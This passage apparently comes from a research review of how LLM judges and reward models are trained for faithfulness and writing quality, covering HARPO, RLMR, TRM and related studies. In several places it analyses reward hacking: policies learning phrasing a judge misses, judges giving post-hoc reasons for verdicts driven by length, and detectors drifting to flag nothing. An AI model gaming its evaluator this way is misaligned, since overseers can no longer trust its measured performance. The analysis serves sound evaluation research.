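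Language models graded the open-ended writing in these comparisons, so they may share some of the judges' preferences. None of the tests measured faithfulness to a source.

Checking a judge's reasons takes extra annotation or computation. Wang, Wang and colleagues needed human critiques for HelpSteer3 and used an outside model to compare them with the judge's. Each training step took 196 seconds instead of 156 for the 7B judge and 766 instead of 655 for the 32B judge, even with much of the scoring done in parallel. Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that annotators who already explain their choices need only list the reasons separately. But for the creative-writing test, the researchers had three people annotate each of 350 examples and discarded 143 because the annotators disagreed.

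Lai and colleagues avoided new human annotation by having Gemini 3 Pro write a reference for every training pair. Using Gemini to check every answer during training would have been too expensive, so they used an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, for that. Their judge's standard for a good reason therefore depends on Gemini's references, including for pairs where no person gave a reason.

### Benchmark scores and usefulness in training

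Lai and colleagues found that two judges with almost the same accuracy on reward-model benchmarks could have opposite effects in training. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B were within 0.6 points of each other on all three test sets, but RRM-32B gave unsound reasons far more often. When each judge supplied the reward for training a copy of Qwen3-8B, the reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse.

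They also compared judges' scores on HelpSteer3 with the performance of the policies they trained. The correlation was 0.366 for verdict accuracy and 0.947 for the share of pairs on which both the verdict and the reasons were right. Much of this difference seems to come from one judge, RRM-32B. Among the other six, all based on Qwen3, the correlations are about 0.81 and 0.90, calculated from the reported scores. The measure that includes reasons still predicts performance slightly better, but six judges are too few to be confident about the difference.

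Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CE-RM*, also start from the gap between benchmark scores and usefulness in training, and credit Wen and colleagues with identifying it. They blame the gap partly on pairwise judging. Many benchmarks use this method, but its results are awkward to turn into rewards for GRPO. They also note that a judge may apply different criteria to each response, which makes the scores hard to compare.

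The 4B judge writes its criteria from the request alone, before it sees any response, and then uses them to score every response. Training rewards the criteria by how often they lead the judge to score the preferred text above the rejected one, and it uses no human-written reasons. Suppose the judge uses one set of criteria to score the preferred text twice, giving 8 and 7, and the rejected text twice, giving 7 and 6.5. The preferred text scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the reward is 0.75.

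On Arena-Hard-v2.0's creative-writing prompts, training with CE-RM raised Qwen3-8B's score from 14.4% to 49.1%. A similar judge without shared criteria raised it to 39.9%, and CompassJudger-1, a public 32B judge, raised it to 39.4%. CE-RM also had a much higher benchmark average than CompassJudger-1 (77.4 against 56.5), so in this comparison the judge with the better benchmark score produced the better policy. The evidence that a high benchmark score can mislead comes mainly from other work, including Lai and colleagues' pair of judges.

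### Testing an explanation on a weaker model

None of these studies rewarded a judge's reasons for a faithfulness verdict. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did, without using human explanations. Its 8B judge reads a document and a claim, reasons in writing, writes an explanation for the user and then gives its verdict. A program passes the document, the claim and the explanation to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a weaker model that gets no further training. If that model gives the correct label, the explanation earns 1 point, and otherwise 0. The judge also earns 1 point for a correct verdict and 1 for a valid format.

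The test is checkable in that the program compares the weaker model's answer with a stored label, so anyone with the same model and settings could repeat it. But it only checks whether the explanation leads to the right answer, not whether the explanation is accurate or complete.

If a claim says the Eiffel Tower was due to come down after ten years, a good explanation would point out that the source gives twenty. An explanation that merely called the claim unsupported could earn the same point if the weaker model accepted it. A poor explanation could also earn the point if the weaker model found the right answer in the document. If the weaker model always copied the verdict implied by the explanation, the explanation would earn its point exactly when the verdict was right. Well-formatted answers would then earn 3 or 1 in total, and GRPO would give them the same advantages as verdict rewards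 of 1 or 0.

The results suggest that the reward did more than teach the judge to state its verdict in the explanation. When Si and colleagues removed the reward, the average explanation score fell from 90.4 to 84.7, while F1 for the verdicts fell only from 86.4 to 85.7. GPT-4.1 graded the explanations for readability, helpfulness and informativeness, only in cases where the verdict was correct. In a separate comparison on 120 examples, people found FaithLens's explanations more informative than GPT-4o's in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%. A stricter version of the reward could remove any statement of the verdict before the weaker model reads the explanation.

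### Whether the reasons produced the verdict

A judge could choose a text because it is longer, then give the reasons a human reader would give for the same choice. Both the verdict and the reasons would pass a check, even though the reasons played no part in the verdict. Wang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk of "post-hoc rationalization". Asking for the reasons first does not remove it, because the model may already favour one text when it starts writing.

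When *R-Align* rewarded only the reasons in one experiment, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted them. Multiplying the two rewards links the verdict and the reasons more closely, but the judge could still earn full reward by getting each right independently. The references in *R-Align* are also partly explanations after the fact, since Gemini 3 Pro had often been told which text was preferred before it wrote them.

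The better policies do not prove that a judge's verdicts depend on its stated reasons, because a reward for reasons could help in other ways. When every verdict in a group is right, only a reward for reasons can still separate better answers from worse ones. Some of R-Align's gain may also come from information in Gemini 3 Pro's references that the verdict-only judges never received. A more direct test would replace a judge's reasons with equally plausible ones favoring the other text and check whether its verdict changed.

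The distinction matters in training because the policy responds to whatever actually determines the verdict. If that were length, the policy would learn to write longer texts, and people reading the judge's sensible reasons would not see the cause. Some evidence on length is reassuring. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that the policy trained with their new judge wrote shorter responses than the one trained with the verdict-only judge.

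## How are the two judgements combined to train a language model?

Yu and colleagues first trained two separate versions of Qwen3-4B, each using one of HA-GRM's judgements as the reward. They trained the faithfulness version on the RAGTruth and HaluEval prompts, and the writing version on creative-writing prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers.

HA-GRM then checked each policy's summaries of 831 documents and its answers to 2,556 questions from MultiHopRAG, which require facts from several documents. Arena-Hard-v2.0 tested writing with its 250 creative prompts and general ability with its 500 hard prompts. A language model scores the responses, as *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* describes.

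| Qwen3-4B | Flagged summaries | Flagged answers | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.34% | 3.29% | 16.95 | 11.16 |
| Faithfulness reward only | 0.72% | 0.98% | 9.74 | 5.29 |
| Writing reward only | 24.31% | 2.66% | 43.35 | 11.45 |

Training with the faithfulness reward cut flagged summaries from 61 to 6, but it also lowered the creative-writing score by more than 40% and the score on hard prompts by more than half. Training with the writing reward more than doubled the creative-writing score, but HA-GRM flagged 202 of the resulting policy's summaries. On question answering, the writing reward slightly lowered the share of flagged answers, so the conflict did not appear there.

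Length may explain part of the conflict. The summaries grew steadily longer under the writing reward and quickly became shorter under the faithfulness reward, and Niu and colleagues found that longer responses in RAGTruth tend to contain more hallucinated spans. The prompts may also have contributed, since each policy was trained on only one kind. Some of the faithfulness policy's decline in writing may come from the lack of creative prompts in its training.

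### Three ways to combine the rewards

HARPO's faithfulness reward depends on the spans that HA-GRM flags. If they cover a share $d$ of the response's length, the reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if HA-GRM flags nothing} \\ -d & \text{if it flags anything.} \end{cases}$$

The writing reward, $W$, comes from comparing the response with a reference answer. Yu and colleagues do not say where the reference comes from or what scale $W$ uses. The examples here set $W$ to 1 if the response beats the reference and 0 if it loses.

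The simplest combination is a fixed average, $(F + W)/2$. Yu and colleagues used it as a baseline. Their own method, which they call the Selective Activation Mechanism, is a gate that counts the writing reward only when HA-GRM flags nothing:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + W & \text{if HA-GRM flags nothing} \\ -d & \text{if it flags anything.} \end{cases}$$

*RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from Tencent, takes a third approach, but it deals with instructions such as word limits, not faithfulness. In one example, an advertising slogan must start with "X" and have at most 15 words. A slogan that breaks these rules gets a writing reward of 9.0 and one that follows them gets 8.9, so training on the writing reward alone would favour the slogan that breaks the rules.

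RLMR subtracts a penalty from the writing reward of every response that breaks a rule. It sets the penalty separately for each group, so that all the rule-breakers end up below the group's average and get negative advantages. For a group of $n$ responses with writing rewards $r_i$, of which $k$ break a rule, the smallest sufficient penalty is

$$\delta = \frac{n\, r_{\max} + n\gamma - \sum_i r_i}{n-k},$$

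where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the rule-breakers and $\gamma$ is the minimum gap below the average. In Liao and colleagues' own illustration, three responses have rewards that add up to 19, and the only rule-breaker has a reward of 8. With $\gamma = 1$, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4. The rule-breaker's reward falls to 4, and the average falls from 6.33 to 5. The formula has to allow for this fall, because the penalty lowers the average as well as the response.

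The next table shows all three methods applied to an invented group of four summaries of the Eiffel Tower passage. The first is faithful but clumsy. The second reads well but names the builder, whom the source does not mention. The other two are clumsy and unfaithful. For RLMR, a flagged span counts as a broken rule and $\gamma$ is 0.1, which makes the penalty 3.4. Each of the last three columns gives the reward, then the advantage under GRPO.

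| Summary | Share flagged | $W$ | Fixed average | HARPO's gate | RLMR's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, clumsy | 0% | 0 | 0.50, +1.09 | 1.00, +1.73 | 0, +1.66 |
| Names the builder, well written | 10% | 1 | 0.45, +0.91 | −0.10, −0.51 | −2.40, −0.07 |
| Unfaithful, clumsy | 10% | 0 | −0.05, −0.91 | −0.10, −0.51 | −3.40, −0.79 |
| More unfaithful, clumsy | 20% | 0 | −0.10, −1.09 | −0.20, −0.71 | −3.40, −0.79 |

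Under the fixed average, training reinforces the second summary almost as strongly as the first. Liao and colleagues make the same objection to fixed weights. When most responses in a group break the rules, a well-written one that breaks them still gets a positive advantage. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves that if GRPO adds rewards before normalising them, any two responses with the same weighted sum get the same advantage, however much their individual rewards differ.

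The gate gives the second and third summaries the same advantage, because writing no longer counts once HA-GRM has flagged a span. RLMR still counts writing, so it gives the second summary an advantage just below zero and discourages the clumsy unfaithful ones much more. RLMR guarantees a negative advantage for a summary that breaks a rule, but that advantage may be too close to zero to have much effect.

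The gate usually gives flagged responses negative advantages too. But if HA-GRM flags every response in a group, those with the smallest flagged shares get positive advantages. RLMR discards any group in which every response breaks a rule, which also avoids dividing by zero in its penalty formula.

### How the gate differs from an average

The gate and the fixed average are more alike than they look. Doubling the average gives $F + W$, and GRPO's normalisation cancels the factor of two. For a response with no flagged spans, $F + W$ is $1 + W$, exactly what the gate gives. The only difference is that a flagged response keeps its writing reward under the average and loses it under the gate. (This assumes that both methods use the same scale for $W$.)

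Even with averaging, a flagged response never outscores a clean one, because a clean response gets at least 0.5 and a flagged one gets less than 0.5 however well it reads. But a flagged response can still have a positive advantage if its reward is above the group's mean, as the second summary's is.

This ordering depends on the scales of the two rewards. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports that combining two rewards before normalising them gave the one on the larger scale roughly ten times as much influence on the updates. It therefore normalises each reward separately, following *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study from NVIDIA.

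Separate normalisation would not help in the Eiffel Tower example. The faithful summary's advantages are +1.73 for faithfulness and −0.58 for writing, which add up to +1.15. The unfaithful summary, which names the builder, has advantages of −0.51 and +1.73, which add up to +1.22. The unfaithful summary has the higher total because normalisation has removed the larger scale that favoured faithfulness. Liu and colleagues also recommend a gate when one reward should take priority.

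HARPO's gate is strict: a response loses its whole writing reward if HA-GRM flags a single phrase. A well-written, faithful summary would receive a reward of 2 if HA-GRM passed it, but −0.02 if HA-GRM wrongly flagged 2% of it. *LazyMem* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, uses a softer gate. Entirely unfaithful content gets no reward, while partly faithful content passes but gets a smaller reward than fully faithful content. This gives GRPO more distinct rewards to learn from, and a faithful text would lose less reward if the judge mistakenly rated it partly faithful rather than entirely unfaithful.

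### From creative writing to source-based tasks

HARPO also changes the mix of prompts during training. At step $t$ of $T$, the share of creative-writing prompts is

$$r(t) = 0.9 \cos\left(\frac{\pi t}{2T}\right) + 0.05.$$

The rest are summarisation and question-answering prompts that include a source.

| Point in training | Creative-writing prompts | Prompts with a source |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 95% | 5% |
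| Halfway | 69% | 31% |
| Three quarters | 39% | 61% |
| End | 5% | 95% |

Creative prompts remain the majority for the first two thirds of training. Yu and colleagues start with them because the pretrained model already writes fluently, which should keep the early updates stable. They keep a few creative prompts until the end to preserve the policy's writing ability. They also tested a fixed mixture and a reverse schedule that starts with source-based tasks.

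In the next table, the three schedules come from one comparison, which presumably kept the gate throughout. The fixed average comes from another.

| Reward | Schedule | Flagged summaries | Flagged answers | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | None | 7.34% | 3.29% | 16.95 |
| Gate | Creative tasks first (HARPO) | 1.08% | 1.02% | 27.54 |
| Gate | Fixed mixture | 4.09% | 1.17% | 23.65 |
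| Gate | Source-based tasks first | 9.64% | 1.72% | 34.30 |
| Fixed average | Not stated | 3.73% | 0.90% | 28.83 |

HARPO had 9 flagged summaries, compared with 31 for the fixed average. Its creative-writing score was 1.3 points lower and it had 26 flagged answers instead of 23, but both differences are small enough to be noise. On the hard prompts, HARPO scored 12.35. The fixed average scored 5.63, close to the 5.29 scored by the policy trained only for faithfulness. Yu and colleagues do not explain the fixed average's low score, which is surprising because the two rewards treat every unflagged response the same way.

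The reverse schedule produced the best creative writing of the three, but HA-GRM flagged more summaries from that policy than from the untrained model, so the gate did not prevent a decline in faithfulness. If this schedule mirrors HARPO's, it ends with 95% creative prompts, so few of the final updates penalise an unfaithful summary.

### Whether the gate or the schedule did the work

The comparison with the fixed average would isolate the effect of the gate if both runs used the same schedule. Yu and colleagues say only that the fixed-average run used "the same training data as HARPO but a different reward strategy". They do not give the order in which that run used the data.

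If the fixed-average run used the creative-first schedule, the gate caused the drop from 31 flagged summaries to 9. If that run used a fixed mixture, it should be compared with the gated run on a fixed mixture, which did worse on all three measures: 4.09% against 3.73% for summaries, 1.17% against 0.90% for answers, and 23.65 against 28.83 for writing. In that case, the whole improvement came from the schedule.

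The gate may well have a modest effect, because it changes the reward only for flagged responses, and HA-GRM flagged about 7% of the untrained model's summaries. It would matter more later in training if the writing reward pushed that share up, as it did in the writing-only run. Creative prompts usually have no source to check against, and Yu and colleagues do not explain how HA-GRM assesses the stories. If it passes them all, the gate never changes the reward on creative prompts, which make up most of the early training.

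The effect of the schedule is also uncertain. Over the whole run, HARPO's schedule draws about 62% of its prompts from creative writing, although creative prompts make up only 45% of the training set (3,000 of 6,669). Yu and colleagues do not report the proportion they used in the fixed mixture. If it matched the training set, the policy trained on that mixture had fewer creative prompts than HARPO, which could explain why it scored about 4 points lower.

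### Results on other models

Yu and colleagues trained four more models with HARPO. Each cell gives the result before and after training.

| Model | Flagged summaries | Flagged answers | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.07% → 2.41% | 4.69% → 2.86% | 2.33 → 2.66 | 2.07 → 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.05% → 1.56% | 1.88% → 0.86% | 4.68 → 6.78 | 4.63 → 4.93 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11.07% → 3.97% | 5.38% → 2.03% | 7.04 → 8.53 | 3.87 → 4.05 |
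| Qwen3-8B | 4.93% → 1.56% | 2.90% → 1.17% | 33.76 → 41.43 | 16.08 → 16.52 |

Every measure improved for every model. The share of flagged summaries fell by 64% to 78%, but most of the other gains were small. For example, the creative-writing gain for Qwen2.5-3B amounts to less than one of the 250 prompts. All four gains on hard prompts are below half a point, so they mainly suggest that training did no harm. Yu and colleagues did not train these models with the fixed average or another schedule, so the results cannot show which part of HARPO helped.

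### Results for RLMR

Liao and colleagues trained a scalar writing model on 200,000 human comparisons and used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to check whether responses followed the instructions. A response passed only if it met every requirement. They then trained four policies on 8,739 writing requests.

The RLMR paper compares RLMR on Qwen2.5-32B with training on either reward alone and on a fixed average of the two. WriteEval, the paper's own test, measures the share of responses that beat a reference answer chosen by human experts. ComplexBench and IFEval measure how well a model follows instructions.

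| Qwen2.5-32B | WritingBench (out of 10) | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 6.14 | 3.93% | 74.78% | 83.36% |
| Writing reward only | 7.05 | 7.95% | 68.42% | 80.41% |
| Instruction reward only | 5.73 | 1.24% | 83.94% | 82.77% |
| Fixed average | 7.13 | 6.40% | 73.91% | 84.04% |
| RLMR without filtering | 7.34 | 9.31% | 77.83% | 87.14% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.56% | 79.04% | 86.65% |

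(Their discussion gives 6.35 instead of 7.05 for the WritingBench score with the writing reward only.)

The single rewards conflict here too. The writing reward made the policy worse at following instructions, and the instruction reward made it worse at writing. In one request, a doctor's reply to a patient had to begin with a specified sentence. The policy trained only for writing wrote a warm letter but left out the sentence. The fixed-average policy included it, but its letter read like a template. The RLMR policy also included it, and its letter read more naturally.

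RLMR beat the fixed average on all four tests, but the full method also filters the training groups. It discards groups in which all responses have very high rewards, all have very low rewards, or all break a rule. RLMR's lead on WritingBench was 0.80 points with this filter and 0.21 without it. Liao and colleagues do not say whether the fixed-average run used the same filter. The penalty therefore seems to help, especially with instructions, but the filter may account for most of the gain on WritingBench.

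Across the four models, RLMR beat the fixed average in 15 of 16 comparisons. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on ComplexBench, where RLMR scored 52.35% and the fixed average scored 53.91%.

RLMR's tests are more independent of its training rewards than HARPO's. Claude 4 Sonnet scored WritingBench and Claude 4 Opus judged WriteEval, and neither supplied rewards in training. A program can check whether a response follows IFEval's instructions. People also compared responses to 200 WriteEval requests, and preferred RLMR to the writing-only policy in 45.5% of cases and to the fixed average in 33.5%. The abstract instead gives a win rate of 72.75%, which would follow from the 45.5% if every other comparison were a tie counted as half a win.

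### Evidence on gates from mathematics

Liu and colleagues tested a gate on a mathematics task with two checkable rewards, one for a correct answer and one for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-7B quickly learned to keep its responses short, which was the easier goal. Cutting the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often the model exceeded the limit.

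Liu and colleagues then counted the length reward only when the answer was correct. This has the same form as HARPO's gate, with correctness in place of faithfulness and length in place of writing. The next table compares the two versions under GRPO and under their separate normalisation (GDPO). Average accuracy is calculated from their scores on five tests, and the last column covers AIME, the hardest of the five.

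| Training method | Length reward | Average accuracy | AIME accuracy | AIME responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Always counted | 68.3% | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO | Only if correct | 68.3% | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | Always counted | 68.9% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO | Only if correct | 70.3% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GRPO, which HARPO also uses, the gate raised accuracy on AIME by 3.1 points but left the average unchanged, because three of the other four scores fell slightly. The model also exceeded the length limit much more often. With separate normalisation instead, the gate raised the average by 1.4 points.

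These results support using a gate to prioritize one goal, although the gate can weaken performance on the other. They are only indirect evidence for HARPO, because the gate in these experiments used a program that reliably checked whether each answer was correct, whereas HARPO's gate depends on a judge that makes mistakes.

### Why 1.08% is not an error rate

HARPO's results table labels the column for flagged summaries "HHEM", the name of the detector that the company Vectara has used for its hallucination leaderboard since 2023 (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025). Yu and colleagues took the leaderboard's 831 documents but used HA-GRM to judge the summaries, so their percentages are not comparable with the leaderboard's.

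Yu and colleagues also measure the policy with HA-GRM, the same judge that trained it. A policy can lower the rate by making fewer unsupported claims or by making unsupported claims that HA-GRM tends to miss, and HA-GRM's verdicts cannot distinguish the two. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that readers should interpret the results with this shared evaluator in mind.

The figure of 1.08% also conflicts with HA-GRM's false alarm rate of 4.2% on RAGTruth's summaries. At that rate, HA-GRM would flag about 35 of HARPO's 831 summaries even if all of them were faithful, but it flagged only 9.

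*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct a measured rate for a judge's errors. Let $f$ be the share of summaries that the judge flags, $s$ the share of flawed summaries it catches, and $a$ the share of sound summaries it wrongly flags. If $h$ is the true share of flawed summaries, then $f = sh + a(1-h)$, and so

$$h = \frac{f-a}{s-a}.$$

With HA-GRM's RAGTruth figures, $s$ is 60.78% and $a$ is 4.17%.

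| Qwen3-4B | Flagged summaries | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.34% | 5.6% |
| Writing reward only | 24.31% | 35.6% |
| Fixed average | 3.73% | −0.8% |
| HARPO | 1.08% | −5.5% |

A negative share is impossible, so HA-GRM's error rates on RAGTruth cannot apply to HARPO's summaries. The new documents may be easier to judge, or newer models' summaries may cause fewer false alarms. Training may also have taught the policy to avoid phrases that HA-GRM flags, whether or not the source supports them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge makes the same errors on every model it compares. That assumption is especially doubtful here because only one of the two models was trained using the judge.

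Hallucination rates can differ widely from one judge to another. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists rates from 6.26% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, while HA-GRM flagged only 5.05% of summaries from the much smaller, untrained Qwen2.5-7B. The difference probably comes more from the judges and test sets than from the models.

There is some reason to expect a real improvement in faithfulness. Niu and colleagues fine-tuned a detector on RAGTruth and used it to choose between responses from Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. According to human labels, 52.4% of randomly chosen responses contained a hallucination, compared with 19.3% of responses in which the detector found none. A detector's verdicts can therefore reduce hallucinations as people mark them, but the 19.3% covers only the 328 of 450 inputs for which a response passed, and those inputs may have been easier.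 Also, neither model had trained against the detector, so neither could yet have learned to exploit its mistakes.

### How reliable the writing scores are

HA-GRM's writing preferences came from Arena-Hard-v2.0, the same benchmark that tested the policy's writing. If its training data included the 250 creative prompts, HA-GRM may have learned what wins on those prompts, and training against it may have taught the policy some of this. That could inflate the policy's gain over the untrained model (from a score of 16.95 to 27.54). It matters less when comparing HARPO with the fixed average, since both policies learned from the same judge.

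Yu and colleagues ran each experiment once, so they cannot show how much the results would vary between training runs. The difference between 9 and 31 flagged summaries is too large to come from the choice of documents alone, but a second run of either method might give a different count. Small differences are even harder to interpret because, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes, a modest bias in the judge can make the worse of two nearly tied models look better. Such a bias could easily decide which method comes out ahead on MultiHopRAG, where HARPO and the fixed average differ by three flagged answers out of 2,556.

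## What should a judge do when the source is wrong?

A policy can earn HARPO's full faithfulness reward by repeating a source's mistake. In May 2024, a search engine advised people to add glue to pizza sauce and eat a rock a day. Pham Van and Tran (2026) point out in *Don't Pick a Winner* that both answers were faithful to the retrieved pages, a forum joke and a satirical article.

A sentence can be faithful or unfaithful, and either kind can be correct or incorrect. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each of the four combinations, taken from answers to queries on Tencent's search engine.

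| Combination | Example | Effect of rewarding faithfulness alone |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful and correct | Vodka can reach 96% alcohol. The documents give the same figure. | Encourages a true statement |
| Faithful but incorrect | The E-Commerce Law makes a seller who fails to deliver pay three to ten times the price. A document says so, but the law sets no such ratio. | Encourages a false statement |
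| Unfaithful but correct | 100 grams of ham sausage contains about 212 kcal. The documents give no figure. | Discourages a true statement |
| Unfaithful and incorrect | Sketching a cube teaches students to combine square and round forms. The documents do not say this, and a cube has no round forms. | Discourages a false statement |

True statements that the source doesn't support are fairly common in summaries. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, labelled 2,044 sentences from machine-written summaries and found that about 9% were true but needed outside knowledge to confirm. One summary said that the golfer Jack Nicklaus had won the Masters six times. The source said only that he had collected six green jackets, so a reader has to know that Masters winners receive one. We can't tell from these labels how often faithful sentences are false, because Ding and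 colleagues assume that the source never contradicts the facts.

### A judge that assesses both

Ma and colleagues built the Thinking-supervised Reward Model (TRM), a judge with 32 billion parameters, to separate faithfulness from correctness. For each sentence of an answer, TRM first assesses whether the source documents support it. It then writes a short reason and assesses whether the sentence is correct, using both the documents and what it learned in training.

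Ma and colleagues open with the example of a document that gives 1949 as the publication date of the novel *1984*. An answer claims that George Orwell wrote the novel in 1949, but he wrote it in 1948. They blame the error on relying too much on a correct but misleading source. But a strict faithfulness judge could catch it without knowing anything about Orwell, because the document gives the publication date, not the date of writing. The claim about the E-Commerce Law is a better case for TRM, since the mistake can't be detected from the document alone.

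The training data came from 2,133 queries, with about four answers to each. Annotators first labelled each sentence as faithful or unfaithful. A different annotator, who could see that label, then checked whether the sentence was correct, using web searches and reference works where necessary. The second annotator also wrote a brief reason that started from the faithfulness label. Of the 93,322 sentences, 13.14% were incorrect. Ma and colleagues do not report how many of the incorrect sentences were faithful, so the data do not show how often a bad source caused the error.

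TRM learned to reproduce the labels and reasons by SFT, then trained with GRPO. The basic reward for each sentence is

$$r = c + 0.5f,$$

where $c$ is the score for correctness and $f$ the score for faithfulness, presumably 1 when the judge's label matches the annotators' and 0 when it does not. A judge that labelled the claim about the E-Commerce Law faithful and correct would earn 0.5, and one that labelled it faithful and incorrect would earn 1.5. Ma and colleagues also added a bonus for catching an incorrect sentence and a penalty for missing one, but do not give their size.

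The next table gives F1 for finding incorrect sentences in 864 test answers, and how often each judge identified the worst answer to a query.

| Judge | F1 on incorrect sentences | Worst answer found |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one score per answer | 0.256 | 32.2% |
| Trained on correctness labels for sentences | 0.319 | 34.8% |
| TRM without written reasons, SFT | 0.324 | 34.8% |
| TRM, SFT | 0.338 | 36.4% |
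| TRM, SFT then reinforcement learning | 0.345 | 36.9% |

Faithfulness labels alone added very little (0.319 to 0.324), and the written reasons added somewhat more. All the scores are low. Flagging every sentence would give an F1 of about 0.22, because 12% of the test sentences are incorrect. TRM's F1 scores on correct and incorrect sentences imply that the final version flagged about 810 of the 9,254 test sentences, about 330 of them correctly. It caught roughly 30% of the errors, and about 59% of its flags were false alarms.

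### Why rewarding correct labels made the judge worse

After reinforcement learning with correctness as the only reward, TRM scored lower than its SFT version on both measures. Adding the faithfulness reward made it better at picking the worst answer but did not improve its F1. Only the version with the bonus and penalty beat the SFT version on both.

Ma and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the path from a faithfulness label to a correctness label is short, with few alternatives to explore, so reinforcement learning tends to find spurious reasoning that happens to end in the right label. Second, most sentences are correct, which pushes the judge towards passing everything.

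The second explanation fits the results better. Suppose the judge gives a sentence a 40% chance of being incorrect. If the reward is 1 for a matching label, the expected reward is 0.4 for flagging the sentence and 0.6 for passing it, so the judge learns to pass it. With a bonus of, say, 0.5 for catching an error and a penalty of, say, 0.5 for missing one, the expected reward is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 for flagging and 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4 for passing, so the judge learns to flag it. During training, F1 fell steadily without the bonus and rose with it, although the bonus did not widen the range of reasoning the judge could explore. Su and colleagues' span detector increasingly returned empty lists for a similar reason.

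The final gain over SFT was small. By the same calculation as before, reinforcement learning helped TRM catch about 10 more of the roughly 1,120 incorrect test sentences.

### Training a policy with the judge

A short, cautious answer can be entirely correct but unhelpful. Ma and colleagues therefore paired TRM with a preference judge, which compared each rollout with an answer that TRM had passed in full. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the sum of the two rewards, with the preference judge's reward given twice the weight.

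The model was trained and tested on Tencent queries and, separately, on CRUD, a public set of Chinese questions with documents. GPT-4.1 checked every sentence of each answer and compared the answer with the untrained model's, in both orders, to judge which was more useful.

| Reward | Tencent: fully correct, of 94 | Tencent: more useful / less useful | CRUD: fully correct, of 100 | CRUD: more useful / less useful |
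|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 48 | | 66 | |
| Preference judge | 53 | 34 / 28 | 76 | 76 / 6 |
| TRM | 50 | 33 / 27 | 84 | 79 / 7 |
| Both | 59 | 43 / 20 | 86 | 85 / 3 |

The increase from 66 to 86 on CRUD is too large to attribute to the choice of questions. The increase from 48 to 59 on Tencent's queries is less certain because there were only 94 queries, and TRM alone added just two fully correct answers there. On CRUD, TRM alone added 18 fully correct answers but lowered the average share of correct sentences from 90.8% to 89.5%, so the remaining errors were concentrated in fewer answers.

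GPT-4.1 supplied no rewards in training, which makes these results more independent than HARPO's. For the Tencent queries, it also received several wrong answers with the mistakes marked. For CRUD, it received no marked answers and was instructed to use the reference documents along with its own knowledge, so it may have missed errors that came from those documents.

Ma and colleagues show that TRM can improve answers. They did not train a policy with a reward for faithfulness alone, so their results don't show whether TRM works better than a judge that trusts the source.

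### Whether the judge knows better than the source

A judge that can overrule a bad source can also overrule a good one. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges follow the reference they are given. They replaced the reference answers to quiz questions with wrong ones and told judges to grade by the reference, so an ideal judge would accept any answer that matched it. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the new reference was a random answer of the same type, mostly because judges rejected answers that matched the new reference. Asking judges to reason step by step or giving them more detailed instructions did not solve the problem. GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points.

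The references in this test were deliberately wrong, but a judge would make the same mistake with a correct source newer than its training data. If a championship had a new winner last month, a judge relying on its memory could penalise a policy for naming the new champion.

Other judges give the source too much weight. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a plausible but wrong document raised false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which models trusted authoritative but false legal sources too readily. It concludes that how far a model follows such a signal depends on the task and the signal's form.

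Pham Van and Tran argue that no fixed rule can work everywhere. They score a correct answer +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. If a share $\pi$ of sources is right, a rule that ignores $\pi$ has an average score of

$$S(\pi) = \pi\,S(1) + (1-\pi)\,S(0),$$

where $S(1)$ is its score when every source is right and $S(0)$ its score when every source is wrong. Always repeating the source scores $\pi - (1-\pi) = 2\pi - 1$. Suppose the model's memory is right 70% of the time, whatever the source says. Always relying on memory then scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. When 90% of sources are right, following them is better, at 0.8. When only half are right, following them scores 0 and memory is better.

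Their remedy is to estimate how reliable each of the model's own claims is and to let the developer set $\pi$. They tested it on questions about a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, after removing or altering facts that the model received. With the larger of two models, their system scored 45.3 (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), and the best existing method scored 29.4. The gain disappeared on questions where the model did not know the answer. These experiments tested question-answering systems, but a judge also has to choose between a document and its own memory. TRM has no setting for how far to trust the documents, so it would have to learn that from the mix of sources in its training data.

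### Right answers reached by unsupported reasoning

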